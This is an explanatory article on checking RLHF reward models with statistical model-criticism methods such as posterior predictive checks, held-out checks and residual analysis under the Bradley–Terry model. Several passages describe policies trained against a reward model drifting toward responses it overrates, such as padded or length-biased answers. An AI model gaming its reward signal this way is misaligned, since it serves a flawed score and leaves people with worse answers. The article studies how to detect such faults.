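# Checking reward and preference models with the methods of statistical model criticism

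## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to criticise one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers fit it to comparisons from many people, who repeatedly look at two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. The developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT, Meta's LLaMA 2 and Anthropic's early Claude models were all trained with a version of it.

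Model criticism, a practice older than reward models, means looking for the specific ways a fitted model fails to match the data. It applies to reward models because they are statistical models of human choices, built on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### Collecting the comparisons

For some tasks, such as arithmetic and coding, a program can check the answers, and developers can use the results as a training signal. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat such checkers as a complement to human feedback, because checkers capture little of helpfulness, tone or style. People have to judge those qualities, and they find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

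In one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries, the prompt asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and the user should check a current source. The rater (the person who compares the responses) preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious. The dataset records the choice but not the reason for it.

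Raters record their preferences on different scales. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which forced raters to favour one response, and a five-point scale in the style of the public leaderboard LMArena, with "about the same" in the middle. Some products collect only a thumbs up or down. Almost everyone then reduces the verdict to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected", so slight and strong preferences look the same in the training data. Strength of preference has to be inferred from how often responses of one kind beat responses of another.

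### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model provides that route. It gives each response to a prompt $x$ a score $r$, and sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\,-\,r(x,B))}}$$

The log-odds of preferring A equal A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A. If A scores higher by 1, the chance is 73%, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, calls this type of reward model the most common.

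Developers build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that has a single output. In the smallest LLaMA model, which has 7 billion parameters, the earlier layers condense the prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers.

Developers fit the network by maximum likelihood, which means that an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Each comparison contributes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores A higher than B by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. If the 4,096 features stayed fixed, this would be an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features,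 as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice the algorithm usually adjusts the whole network, including the features, which makes the model far more flexible than a regression.

Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so the data can tell us about gaps between responses to the same prompt but cannot determine the scores themselves. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. If a poem scores 3 and a recipe scores 2 as responses to different prompts, the scores therefore do not show that the poem is better. For the same reason, a histogram of raw scores across prompts is a poor basis for checking the model.

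### The score as a target

The fitted scores now become the goal for a language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a model that has already practised imitating good human-written answers. It then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

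where $y$ is a response that the policy produces. The left-hand term is the policy's average score. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: for each response, take the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes it than the reference did, and average this over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and $\tau$ sets the price of departure. Without the penalty, the policy could drift far from sensible text in pursuit of flaws in the reward model.

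Developers usually approach the maximum in small steps, for which proximal policy optimisation became the standard algorithm in early large systems. The maximum itself has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, so the constant cancels out. The ambiguity in the raw scores therefore does not affect the policy.

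A reward model is used both to predict raters' choices and as a target for optimising a policy, and an error in the gap between two responses' rewards can be too small to notice in one use but large in the other. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the reward model gives 1.2. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-reward response is then 77% instead of 73%, which is a slight error. But with $\tau = 0.1$, the best policy's odds between the two responses are wrong by a factor of $e^2$, which is more than seven.

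Training the policy also changes which responses the reward model has to score. Liu and colleagues note that training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, and that such responses may have been rare or absent among the comparisons. The policy then typically produces repetitive or padded answers that score well but that people dislike. Lambert therefore calls a reward model's accuracy at predicting choices "a proxy for a proxy".

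### Assumptions, and what follows when they fail

The scores together with the rule that turns them into choice probabilities make up the preference model, the full claim about how raters choose. It rests on these assumptions:

- Each response to a prompt has one score, whatever response stands on the other side of the comparison.
- The link is logistic: a given gap in scores always means the same log-odds, for good responses and bad ones alike.
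- Judgements are independent, so that given the scores, one choice carries no information about the next.
- Raters are interchangeable. Everyone chooses by the same scores and with the same amount of noise.

None of these assumptions is safe. Lambert observes that a single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's culture and the interface they use, and that people's preferences shift with framing and over time. Liu and colleagues stress that raters differ in expertise, attention and values. Some researchers give each rater a reliability parameter that multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores, so that a careless rater's choices are modelled as closer to random, but this still assumes that a rater is equally reliable on every subject, such as poetry and tax law.

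Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that does without a separate reward model, still relies on the same assumptions, chiefly the Bradley–Terry rule. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express each score gap in terms of the policy's own probabilities, then fits those probabilities directly to the comparisons.

A model family is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. More data will fix a bad estimate but not misspecification. For example, suppose a pool of raters compares three responses, A, B and C. Half of the raters follow the Bradley–Terry rule, with a score gap of 3 between A and B and between B and C. The other half toss a coin every time, which is the Bradley–Terry rule with gaps of zero. Across the pool, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time.

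No three scores can reproduce those pooled figures, even though each rater in the example follows the model. A probability of 73% for both neighbouring pairs requires a score gap of about 1 in each, which makes the gap between A and C about 2 and the predicted probability 88%. Given unlimited comparisons, in equal numbers for each pair, maximum likelihood gives a compromise of 67% for each neighbouring pair and 80% for A and C. A larger network would give the same result, since it still assigns each response a single number.

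Theory predicts this sort of compromise. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, review how, as a false model is fitted to more data, the estimates concentrate around the parameter values whose predictions are closest to the truth, again measured by KL divergence. Those predictions may still be far from the truth in the respects that matter to the user. The damage, they write, can range "from non-existent to profound". In the example with A, B and C, the model gets the ranking right but the probabilities wrong, so how serious the error is depends on whether the user needs the ranking or the probabilities.

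### Estimation and criticism

The fitting algorithm doesn't detect any of this, because it returns scores whether or not the formula holds. The statistician George Box built a theory of scientific inference around this problem. In papers of the 1960s and 1970s, he described research as a loop in which an investigator proposes a model, fits it, finds where it falls short and revises it. *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) gave the loop a formal basis by splitting inference into estimation, which learns the parameters of a model taken as given, and criticism, which checks whether the model is compatible with the data.

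Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, restates the split in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior distribution over the parameters $\theta$, and after seeing data $y$ arrives at a posterior distribution. Under a set of assumptions $A$, the joint probability of data and parameters factors into two pieces:

$$p(y, \theta \mid A) = p(\theta \mid y, A)\; p(y \mid A)$$

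The posterior, $p(\theta \mid y, A)$, contains everything the analyst needs to estimate $\theta$. Because it is conditional on $A$, it can't show whether $A$ is adequate. The predictive distribution, $p(y \mid A)$, gives the probability of every possible dataset if the assumptions hold. The analyst can compute it before seeing any data, and then check where the real data fall in it.

Box illustrates this with ten trials that have an unknown success rate. The prior has a mean of 0.2 and carries about as much weight as twenty earlier trials. Three trials succeed. The predictive probability of exactly three successes is 0.17, so the result gives no reason to doubt the model. If eight had succeeded, the posterior would still be a smooth curve, with a mean of 0.4 and only slightly more spread than after three successes. Someone who looked only at the posterior would report a rate of about 0.4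 and notice no problem. But the predictive probability of eight or more successes is about 0.0013, so either the prior or the description of the trials is badly off.

Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, made this point a rule: inferences from the posterior are appropriate only after predictive checks have failed to discredit the model. Machine learning researchers have not routinely followed it. Blei (2011) complained in his lecture notes, *Posterior Predictive Checks*, that the field had produced many new building blocks for models but little guidance on how to diagnose them.

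Box's version of the check depends on the prior, which makes it a poor fit for reward models because hardly anyone has serious prior beliefs about billions of network weights. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, offered a version that depends on the prior much less. This version, the posterior predictive check, compares real data with data simulated from the fitted model. Rubin was arguing against the common idea that a Bayesian specifies one model and lets every inference follow automatically. In a passage quoted in Blei's notes, Rubin asks what one would expect to see in hypothetical repetitions of the study, given the data already in hand. If the model is suitable, the repetitions should resemble the real data in "relevant ways", which the analyst has to choose.

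Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended the method. They chose the word "assessment" over "testing" because they wanted to measure how a model and its data differ, and thought statisticians had spent too much effort on whether models are true. One of their examples is a model of a brain scan with 22,464 detector counts. If the model were right, a standard measure of total misfit should have been below about 23,000, but it was near 30,000. They could tell from this that something was wrong, even though they had no rival model to put in its place. They could also list possible causes: an error in the equations that link the image to the detectors, counts that were not independent, more variation than the model allowed, or the division of a continuous image into pixels.

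### Finding a fault and ranking models

Benchmarks for reward models score each candidate by how often it agrees with a set of recorded preferences, then rank the candidates. Blei (2014), in *Build, Compute, Critique, Repeat*, separates model criticism from this sort of selection because it is worth knowing where a model fails even if there is no other model to choose. A ranking can also hide what a user most needs to know. Suppose two reward models each agree with raters on 75% of comparisons held out of training. One errs mainly when the two responses are nearly equal in quality, while the other tends to score the longer response higher, whatever its content. The benchmark gives them the same score, but a policy trained against the length-biased one would probably learn to pad its responses.

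Gelman and Shalizi give an example of model criticism that uses the same logistic formula as a reward model. They wanted to estimate how rich, middle-income and poor people vote in each American state. Their first model set the log-odds of a Republican vote at $a_s + bx$, where $x$ is family income on a five-point scale from −2 to 2 and $a_s$ is a separate intercept for each state, high in Utah and low in California. The slope $b$ was the same for every state, so a given rise in income shifted the log-odds by the same amount everywhere in the model.

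They then graphed each state's average survey response at each income level, along with the fitted curve. The curves did not follow the points, so they let the slope differ by state, replacing $b$ with $b_s$. They learned from the new fit that income divides voters far more sharply in a poor state like Mississippi than in a rich one like Connecticut. The departures from the common slope were sizeable, and the slopes were shallower in richer states, a pattern far more informative than random scatter of the same size would have been.

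After the 2008 election they tried to estimate voting by ethnic group as well, and comparison with the data showed that the improved model's varying slopes were no longer enough. The version they settled on allows the effect of income to be nonlinear and even to reverse. It still showed an odd bump in support for John McCain in New York's second income category, which they thought worth checking against other surveys. They never computed the probability that any of the models was true.

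In a reward model, the length of a response could play the role of income, and the type of prompt the role of the state. Raters may like long explanations but dislike long answers to yes-or-no questions. A neural network can learn this without anyone writing $b_s$ into a formula, and a graph of reward against length for each type of prompt would show whether it had.

When a graph does not settle the question, a calculation helps. The p-value of a check is the probability, if the model were true, of a discrepancy at least as large as the one in the data. Power is the probability that a test detects a departure of a given size. In the earlier example of the mixed pool of raters, a reward model that fits the two neighbouring pairs gives A an 88% chance against C. If A wins only 14 of 20 fresh comparisons, the p-value is 0.03, low enough for many people to reject the model. But a test that rejects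 at 14 wins or fewer has a power of just 39% when the true rate is 75%, so it would miss this fault more often than not. A comparable test with 200 comparisons would almost never miss it.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Every model is an approximation, so with enough data almost any model will produce a tiny p-value, and Gelman and Shalizi see no interest in showing that a model is false when everyone already knew it was. They recommend picking an error that would undermine a particular inference and designing a check sensitive to that error. Passing the check supports the model only to the extent that the check would probably have caught the error if it were there.

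### The case against checking without a rival

Many Bayesians have rejected this line of thought. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who wrote in 1995 that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". The argument behind his remark is good on its own terms. It starts with a collection of every probability model you would be willing to entertain. Rejecting the entire collection would mean giving up on probability models altogether. If you discover that you would entertain a model outside the collection, you add it and compute again. At each stage, the posterior probabilities of the rival models are all the assessment you need, and a check that considers no rival model adds nothing. Blei acknowledges that on some theoretical accounts model criticism is "incoherent".

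Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can assemble the collection, because there are always specifications worth considering that a researcher hasn't thought of. An extra entry for "none of the above" would have to give the data some probability, and including it can substantially change the other posterior probabilities. They add the technical objection that features of a model that hardly affect the estimates within it can enormously change the comparison between models. They also point to physics around 1900, when Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies had clearly exposed problems with Newtonian theory before anyone had a replacement.

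When two theories compete, they prefer to build a larger model that contains both. Political scientists, for instance, have compared the theory that voters pick the party nearest to them on the issues with the theory that voters pick a party on their side of the issues and favour one further from the centre. Voters may well do some of each. They also concede that posterior probabilities of models can be useful for prediction, and that p-values can drastically overstate the evidence against a hypothesis.

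For reward models their answer seems right, mainly because the candidate models often share the assumption in doubt. Schervish's remedy works once somebody has thought of the better model, and a failed check is one way people come to think of it. Until then, the posterior probabilities only rank the models already proposed. Suppose two networks are fitted to the mixed pool's choices, and one is slightly closer to the data. With enough comparisons, the posterior probability of the closer network would pass 99%, but that network would still give A about an 80% chance of beating C, when raters choose A 75% of the time.

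## Can a reward model reproduce the judgements it was trained on?

A network with billions of weights can memorise its training comparisons. If it gives every recorded choice a probability of 99%, it will reproduce nearly all of them, but the developer won't learn from this whether it describes how people choose. Rubin's posterior predictive check is a more useful test. It compares votes simulated from the fitted model with the real votes, and the simulated votes should show, for example, about as much agreement between raters.

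### The check, step by step

A simulated dataset here is the original set of comparisons with made-up votes. To run the check, an analyst does the following:

1. Keep the prompts, the pairs of responses and the number of votes on each pair exactly as they are in the real data.
2. Draw one set of parameters from the posterior distribution.
3. Score the responses with those parameters, turn each score gap into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and draw every vote at random with that probability.
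4. Compute a statistic $T$ from the simulated votes, for example the share of pairs on which all the raters agree.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and see where the real value of $T$ falls among the simulated ones.

Analysts often summarise the result as a p-value, the share of the $R$ simulated datasets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,T(y^{(j)}) \ge T(y)\,\right]$$

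where $y$ stands for the real votes and $y^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th simulated set. A value very close to 0 or 1 means that the model would rarely produce votes like the real ones. A histogram of the simulated values, with the real value marked on it, also shows how large the discrepancy is.

Step 1 is easy to overlook. Stan's *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter in the manual for a widely used Bayesian modelling program, notes that this step distinguishes the check from ordinary prediction, which usually concerns new inputs. A reward model doesn't predict which prompts people send or which responses a language model writes, so the analyst has no reason to simulate them.

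### A calibrated model that fails

Suppose five raters vote on each of 500 pairs of responses. For every pair, the reward model gives the response it scores higher a 70% chance of winning each vote. In fact, that response has a 90% chance in half of the pairs and a 50% chance in the other half. The model is still perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, because the higher-scoring response gets 70% of the votes overall.

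The model nevertheless gets the number of unanimous pairs badly wrong. All five raters agree if they all pick the higher-scoring response or all pick the other one, so the model implies a rate of

$$0.7^5 + 0.3^5 \approx 0.17$$

while the true rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9^5 + 0.1^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5^5 + 0.5^5) \approx 0.33$$

The simulated datasets would each contain about 85 unanimous pairs, and the real one about 163. The unanimous share has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points across simulations. The real share is about nine standard deviations above the simulated average, so the model clearly fails to reproduce it.

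This fault would matter in training. A 70% chance corresponds to a score gap of 0.85, so the model gives every pair that gap. The true gap is 2.2 in the clear cases and zero in the toss-ups. A policy trained on these scores would get too little reward for improvements that nearly everyone notices and some reward for differences on which raters are evenly split.

The check doesn't show why there are too many unanimous pairs, since the same excess would appear if the raters had seen each other's votes. It also needs several votes on each pair. With one vote per pair and no other information about the pairs, a dataset made up entirely of 70% cases can't be distinguished from an even mixture of 90% and 50% cases.

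### Choosing a statistic

The overall share of votes for the higher-scoring response would have been a useless statistic in this example, because the model already matches it. Stan's manual illustrates the problem with count data that have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. The Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, has a single parameter that sets both the mean and the spread, so with a mean of 5 its standard deviation must be about 2.2. The fitted model matches the mean, so a check on the mean gives a p-value of 0.49, while a check on the standard deviation gives a p-value of zero.

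In a reward model, fitting guarantees more matches of this kind than one might expect. Maximum likelihood adjusts the weight on each last-layer feature until the slope of the log-likelihood is zero, which for feature $k$ means

$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, d_{ik} = 0$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the rater chose response A in comparison $i$ and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of that choice, and $d_{ik}$ is A's value on the feature minus B's. If one of the features were the length of the response, the equation would force the simulated votes to favour longer responses by exactly as much, on average, as the real votes do. A check on the average difference in length between chosen and rejected responses would therefore pass, even if raters' taste for length depends on the type of prompt. The analyst would have to compute the difference separately for each type, which the fitting has not forced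 to agree. (Developers who stop training early or penalise large weights get only an approximate match.)

Different statistics also detect different faults. Take the same model, which predicts 70% everywhere, but suppose that the raters differ and the pairs don't. Half of the raters pick the higher-scoring response 90% of the time, and the other half pick at random. Five randomly chosen raters vote on each pair, and each rater judges 100 pairs. The natural statistic for this fault is the standard deviation, across raters, of how often each one agrees with the reward model.

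| Statistic | Model's simulations | If pairs differ | If raters differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the higher-scoring response | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Unanimous pairs | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Spread between raters, in points | 4.6 | 4.6 | 20 |

Checking how often raters are unanimous doesn't detect differences between raters, because five randomly chosen raters still cast five independent votes with a 70% chance each. For a similar reason, checking the spread between raters doesn't detect differences between pairs. An analyst who runs only one of these checks could accept a model with a large fault.

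Counting cyclic triads, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, helps test whether a single score per response is enough. The simulation is needed here because random votes produce cycles even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. If raters toss a coin every time, a quarter of triads are cyclic. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, with one vote per pair, 13% are still cyclic. So a developer who finds cycles in 12% of triads may not have found a problem.

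### What stands in for the posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior distribution over the weights of a large network, so step 2 needs a substitute. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of estimating the uncertainty in a reward model's scores. Each can supply the draws, although the study does not test them in posterior predictive checks.

The simplest approach is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points and treat each as one draw. Training complete networks takes a lot of computation, so a developer can instead keep one pretrained network fixed and train several small scoring heads on top of it. All the heads then share the same features, so their disagreement doesn't reflect uncertainty about the features themselves. Another option is to give each member its own low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable adjustments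 throughout the network. This takes much more computation, and the researchers ran it only on networks of up to 4 billion parameters, although the networks they studied went up to 32 billion.

A third method, dropout, needs only one trained network. It switches off a random set of internal values each time the network runs, so the scores vary between runs. *RewardUQ* applied dropout just before the last layer of models trained by direct preference optimisation. It also limited its models to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required.

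The last-layer Laplace approximation fixes all the weights except those in the last layer, and fits a Gaussian to the posterior of those weights around its peak. The Gaussian's width depends on how much information each comparison carries, which is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the first response is preferred. This factor never exceeds one quarter, but to save computation the researchers followed earlier work in setting it to 1. That may do little harm in their study, where a separate multiplier sets the width of the uncertainty intervals. But if an analyst sampled weights directly from this version, their standard deviation would be at most about half the correct value wherever the data outweigh the prior.

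The Laplace approximation ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from an AI. Methods that kept the network fixed did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model. The choice and size of the starting network mattered more than the choice of method.

When simulating votes from an ensemble, the analyst has to draw whole members rather than mix scores from different ones. The Bradley–Terry formula ignores any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so two members can agree on every gap and still assign very different scores. The constant cancels when both scores in a gap come from the same member. An ensemble of five provides only five draws of the parameters, however many sets of votes the analyst simulates from each.

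The substitute that takes the least computation is to simulate votes from a single set of fitted weights, which is how most reward models come, instead of from a distribution. The simulations then include the randomness of raters' votes but leave out uncertainty about the scores. That omission would hardly matter in the unanimity example, where the discrepancy is nine standard deviations, but in a closer case it could make a sound model look faulty.

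### Eight language models choose between films

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, ran a check of this kind from a single set of fitted scores. They tested eight language models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, and used no human raters. The researchers repeatedly showed each model the titles and years of two films from a list of 200 and asked which it preferred. They collected 20,000 answers from each model and fitted a Bradley–Terry score for every film.

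They then took every triad of films whose three pairs had all been compared and counted the cycles. For comparison, they simulated answers from the fitted scores, with the same number of comparisons for each pair. Depending on the language model, cycles appeared in 3.8–12.7% of triads in the real answers and 16.1–19.9% in the simulated ones. The real rate was well below the simulated rate for all eight language models.

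The shortage of cycles means that the answers were more orderly than the fitted model predicts. An excess would have been evidence against giving each film a single score. The shortage probably arose because the researchers set the language model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. When they asked the same question ten times, the answers agreed with the majority answer 96–100% of the time on average. The Bradley–Terry formula treats each answer as the toss of a weighted coin, so it predicts cycles that a nearly deterministic language model doesn't produce.

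Jee and Shaw conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is a conservative approximation. That seems fair for the ranking of the films but too generous for the probabilities. Under the formula, a small score gap means that a language model would often change its answer if asked again, but these language models rarely did. The scores also predicted only 69–83% of held-out answers, which the researchers put at 82–90% of the maximum that each language model's consistency would permit. For the language model at 69%, that maximum can't have been above 84%, well below the near-perfect agreement on repeated questions. Its answers probably also depended on something that the repeated questions held constant, perhaps which film came first.

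Human raters repeat their own judgements much less reliably, so the result is only weak evidence about whether human votes would contain too few cycles. It is more relevant to reward models trained on the verdicts of a single AI judge.

### Using the data twice

Two papers from 2000, one by Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura and the other by Bayarri and Berger, made the main objection to posterior predictive checks. The analyst fits the parameters to the real votes and then compares simulations from those parameters with the same votes, so fitting has already pulled the simulations towards the data. If the model is correct, a p-value should fall below 0.05 in 5% of datasets and below 0.5 in half of them, but posterior predictive p-values tend to bunch around 0.5. Statisticians call them conservative because small values are too rare. A clear failure is still strong evidence against the model,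 but a pass may be very weak evidence that the model is correct.

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, work through an extreme case. They fit a normal distribution with an unknown mean to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and use the sample average as the statistic. As the dataset grows, the p-value settles at 0.5, just as it does when the data are normally distributed. This happens whenever the statistic is perfectly correlated with the fitted parameters, and a statistic that is independent of them avoids the problem. When the correlation is only partial, it is hard to know how much power the check has lost.

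As one remedy, Robins and colleagues proposed recalibrating the p-value by treating each simulated dataset as real, refitting the model, computing a new p-value, and ranking the original p-value among the results. For a reward model, 200 simulated datasets would require 200 more training runs. The extra training might not be worthwhile, because recalibration corrects the false-alarm rate without restoring power. In the Cauchy example, the recalibrated p-value has the same distribution whether the model is right or wrong. Bayarri and Berger suggested removing the statistic's information from the posterior before simulating, but that calculation can be difficult and has to be redone for every statistic.

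It is more practical to fit the model to one part of the data and check it on another. Moran and colleagues tested this on a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients. When they gave the model too much freedom, it overfitted badly. The held-out check rejected it, but the ordinary check and two recalibrated versions did not. The held-out check would also reject the network that memorises its training votes, because on new comparisons the network might still simulate 99% agreement with its own ranking when raters agree with that ranking only 70% of the time.

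To check unanimity, the analyst should hold out whole pairs, because if some votes on a pair are used for training and others for the check, the model has already seen part of the answer. To check cycles, it is better to hold out whole prompts, because a random tenth of the comparisons would include all three comparisons in a triad only once in a thousand. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, describe a harder case, the mapping of underground rock from the travel times of seismic waves. The measurements depend on one another so strongly that a suitable held-out set is difficult to construct, and recalibration requires solving a computationally demanding equation many times.

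Holding data out may also make misspecification harder to detect, because the posterior is based on much less data (*LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, 2026). A held-out check can also miss misspecification if the statistic is poorly chosen. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, prove that if the model gets the average value of the statistic right, the power of a single split may never approach 100%, however much data there is. In the earlier example, suppose the analyst draws new pairs at random from the even mixture of clear cases and toss-ups, and checks the overall share of votes for the higher-scoring response. At the 5% level, that check would reject the model only about 14% of the time, whether there were 500 pairs or 5 million.

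Li and Huggins therefore also propose a divided check, which computes p-values on several separate splits and combines them. A 14% failure rate can't be detected from one split, but it would stand out over a hundred, where a correct model should fail about five times. They find that the single split has more power when the dataset is small or the fault is large, and that the divided check has more power when the dataset is large or the fault is subtle. One split would be enough to check unanimity in the example.

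Holding data out also makes it easier to tell when a single set of fitted weights is enough. If the statistic is a simple average and the analyst treats the fitted value as exact, a nominal 5% test rejects a correct model about 17% of the time when the held-out set is as large as the training set, and about 6% of the time when there is one held-out comparison for every nine in training. A neural network's errors are more complicated than this, but *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) does apply held-out checks to neural networks while treating the fitted parameters as fixed. In a simpler linear model, the paper's p-values were close to uniform over 500 simulated datasets, as they should be.

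A model that passes a well-calibrated check may still be no better than a much cruder one. Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2021), in *Posterior Predictive Null Checks*, propose simulating data from one model and running another model's check on them. In their first example, the data come from three clusters, and models with one, two, three and four clusters all pass their own held-out checks. Data simulated from the one- and two-cluster models fail the three-cluster model's check. Data simulated from the three-cluster model pass the four-cluster model's check, so the fourth cluster adds nothing that the check can detect.

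A natural baseline for a reward model is a formula that scores responses by length alone. If votes simulated from that formula pass the same check as the reward model, passing is not evidence that the reward model has learned anything beyond length.

### Applications so far

A literature search found no posterior predictive check of a reward model trained on human comparisons. Several related papers check models of other kinds of contest. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) includes a posterior predictive check of a Bradley–Terry model, but the model compares machine-learning algorithms by their performance on datasets. *Investigating Experiential Effects in Online Chess using a Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis* (2025) fits a model to the first half of a set of games, simulates the second half, and compares the simulated changes in a player's rating with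 the real ones.

Other work comes closer to reward models but leaves out either the human votes or the simulation. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates an approximate posterior over a linear reward with a Bradley–Terry likelihood, as step 2 requires. However, the "preferred" responses in its data were not chosen by people but generated by a language model trained to satisfy a toxicity classifier. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) tests Bradley–Terry scores on held-out verdicts, but the judges are AI systems. It flags possible misspecification when the scores predict worse than each pair's raw win rate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses human choices and measures which of two preference models gives them the higher likelihood. This ranks the two models, but both could still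 fit the data poorly.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) offers a useful way to report the result. The study fitted models to choices that people and language models made over repeated trials, then simulated 2,000 complete datasets for each group. It counted a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages lay within 0.05 of the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fixed tolerance prevents a model from failing over a trivial discrepancy just because the dataset is huge. The model in the unanimity example would fail this test too, since 0.17 and 0.33 differ by 0.16.

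Running the unanimity check on a human-trained reward model takes little computation. With a single set of weights, the developer scores 1,000 held-out responses once, and simulating the votes takes almost no time. The main expense is collecting 2,500 human votes, five on each of 500 pairs. The same budget could instead buy single votes on 2,500 different pairs.

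## What patterns remain in a reward model's errors?

Single votes on 2,500 pairs can reveal the same fault as the unanimity check if the analyst knows something that separates the clear pairs from the toss-ups. For example, the clear pairs might be answers to factual questions and the toss-ups might be poems. Sorting the pairs by type of prompt would then show that the higher-scoring response wins about 90% of the votes on factual questions and about 50% on poems, while the model predicts 70% for both. With 1,250 votes of each type, each gap is about 15 standard errors.

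### From one residual to an average

The raw residual of a comparison is the observed outcome minus the predicted probability:

$$e_i = y_i - p_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the rater chose response A and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the model's probability that the rater chooses A. If the model gives A a 71% chance, the residual is 0.29 when A wins and −0.71 when A loses. The Pearson residual divides this by the standard deviation that the model implies for the vote:

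$$z_i = \frac{y_i - p_i}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

Dividing each residual by its predicted standard deviation puts confident and unconfident predictions on the same scale. When the model gives a response a 71% chance of being preferred, the standardized residual is 0.64 if the response wins and −1.57 if it loses. At 95%, a loss gives −4.36.

Even a residual as large as −4.36 will turn up in one of every twenty such comparisons if the model is right. A vote is always 0 or 1, so it can never match a prediction of 71%, and a single residual can't show whether the predicted probability was wrong or the vote was just unlikely. The overall size of the residuals doesn't help much either. In the example with facts and poems, the squared Pearson residuals average 1, just as they would if the true chance were 70% everywhere. Averaging the signed residuals within a group is much more informative, because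 chance variation tends to cancel out, leaving any consistent error.

The analyst first has to decide which response counts as A, without using the vote. Many datasets list the chosen response first, and if A is always the chosen response, every residual is positive and the average shows nothing about bias. A should be the longer response when studying length, and the response the rater saw first when studying the effect of screen position.

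Take 400 held-out pairs in which one response is much longer than the other. The model predicts that the longer one wins 71% of the time, and it wins 60%. If the model were right, the standard error of the observed share would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{400}} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 percentage points. The gap of 11 points is therefore 4.8 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in a million tries. In terms of scores, 71% means an average advantage of about 0.9 for the longer response and 60% means about 0.4, so the model overrates the longer response by roughly 0.5. That is more than twice the error of 0.2 that, in an earlier example, distorted a policy's odds by a factor of seven.

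The standard error assumes that the 400 votes are independent. If they come from only 100 prompts, with four pairs each and a correlation of 0.3 between residuals on the same prompt, the standard error rises to 3.1 points and the gap is only 3.5 standard errors. That is still strong evidence, but a gap of 5 points would no longer be noteworthy.

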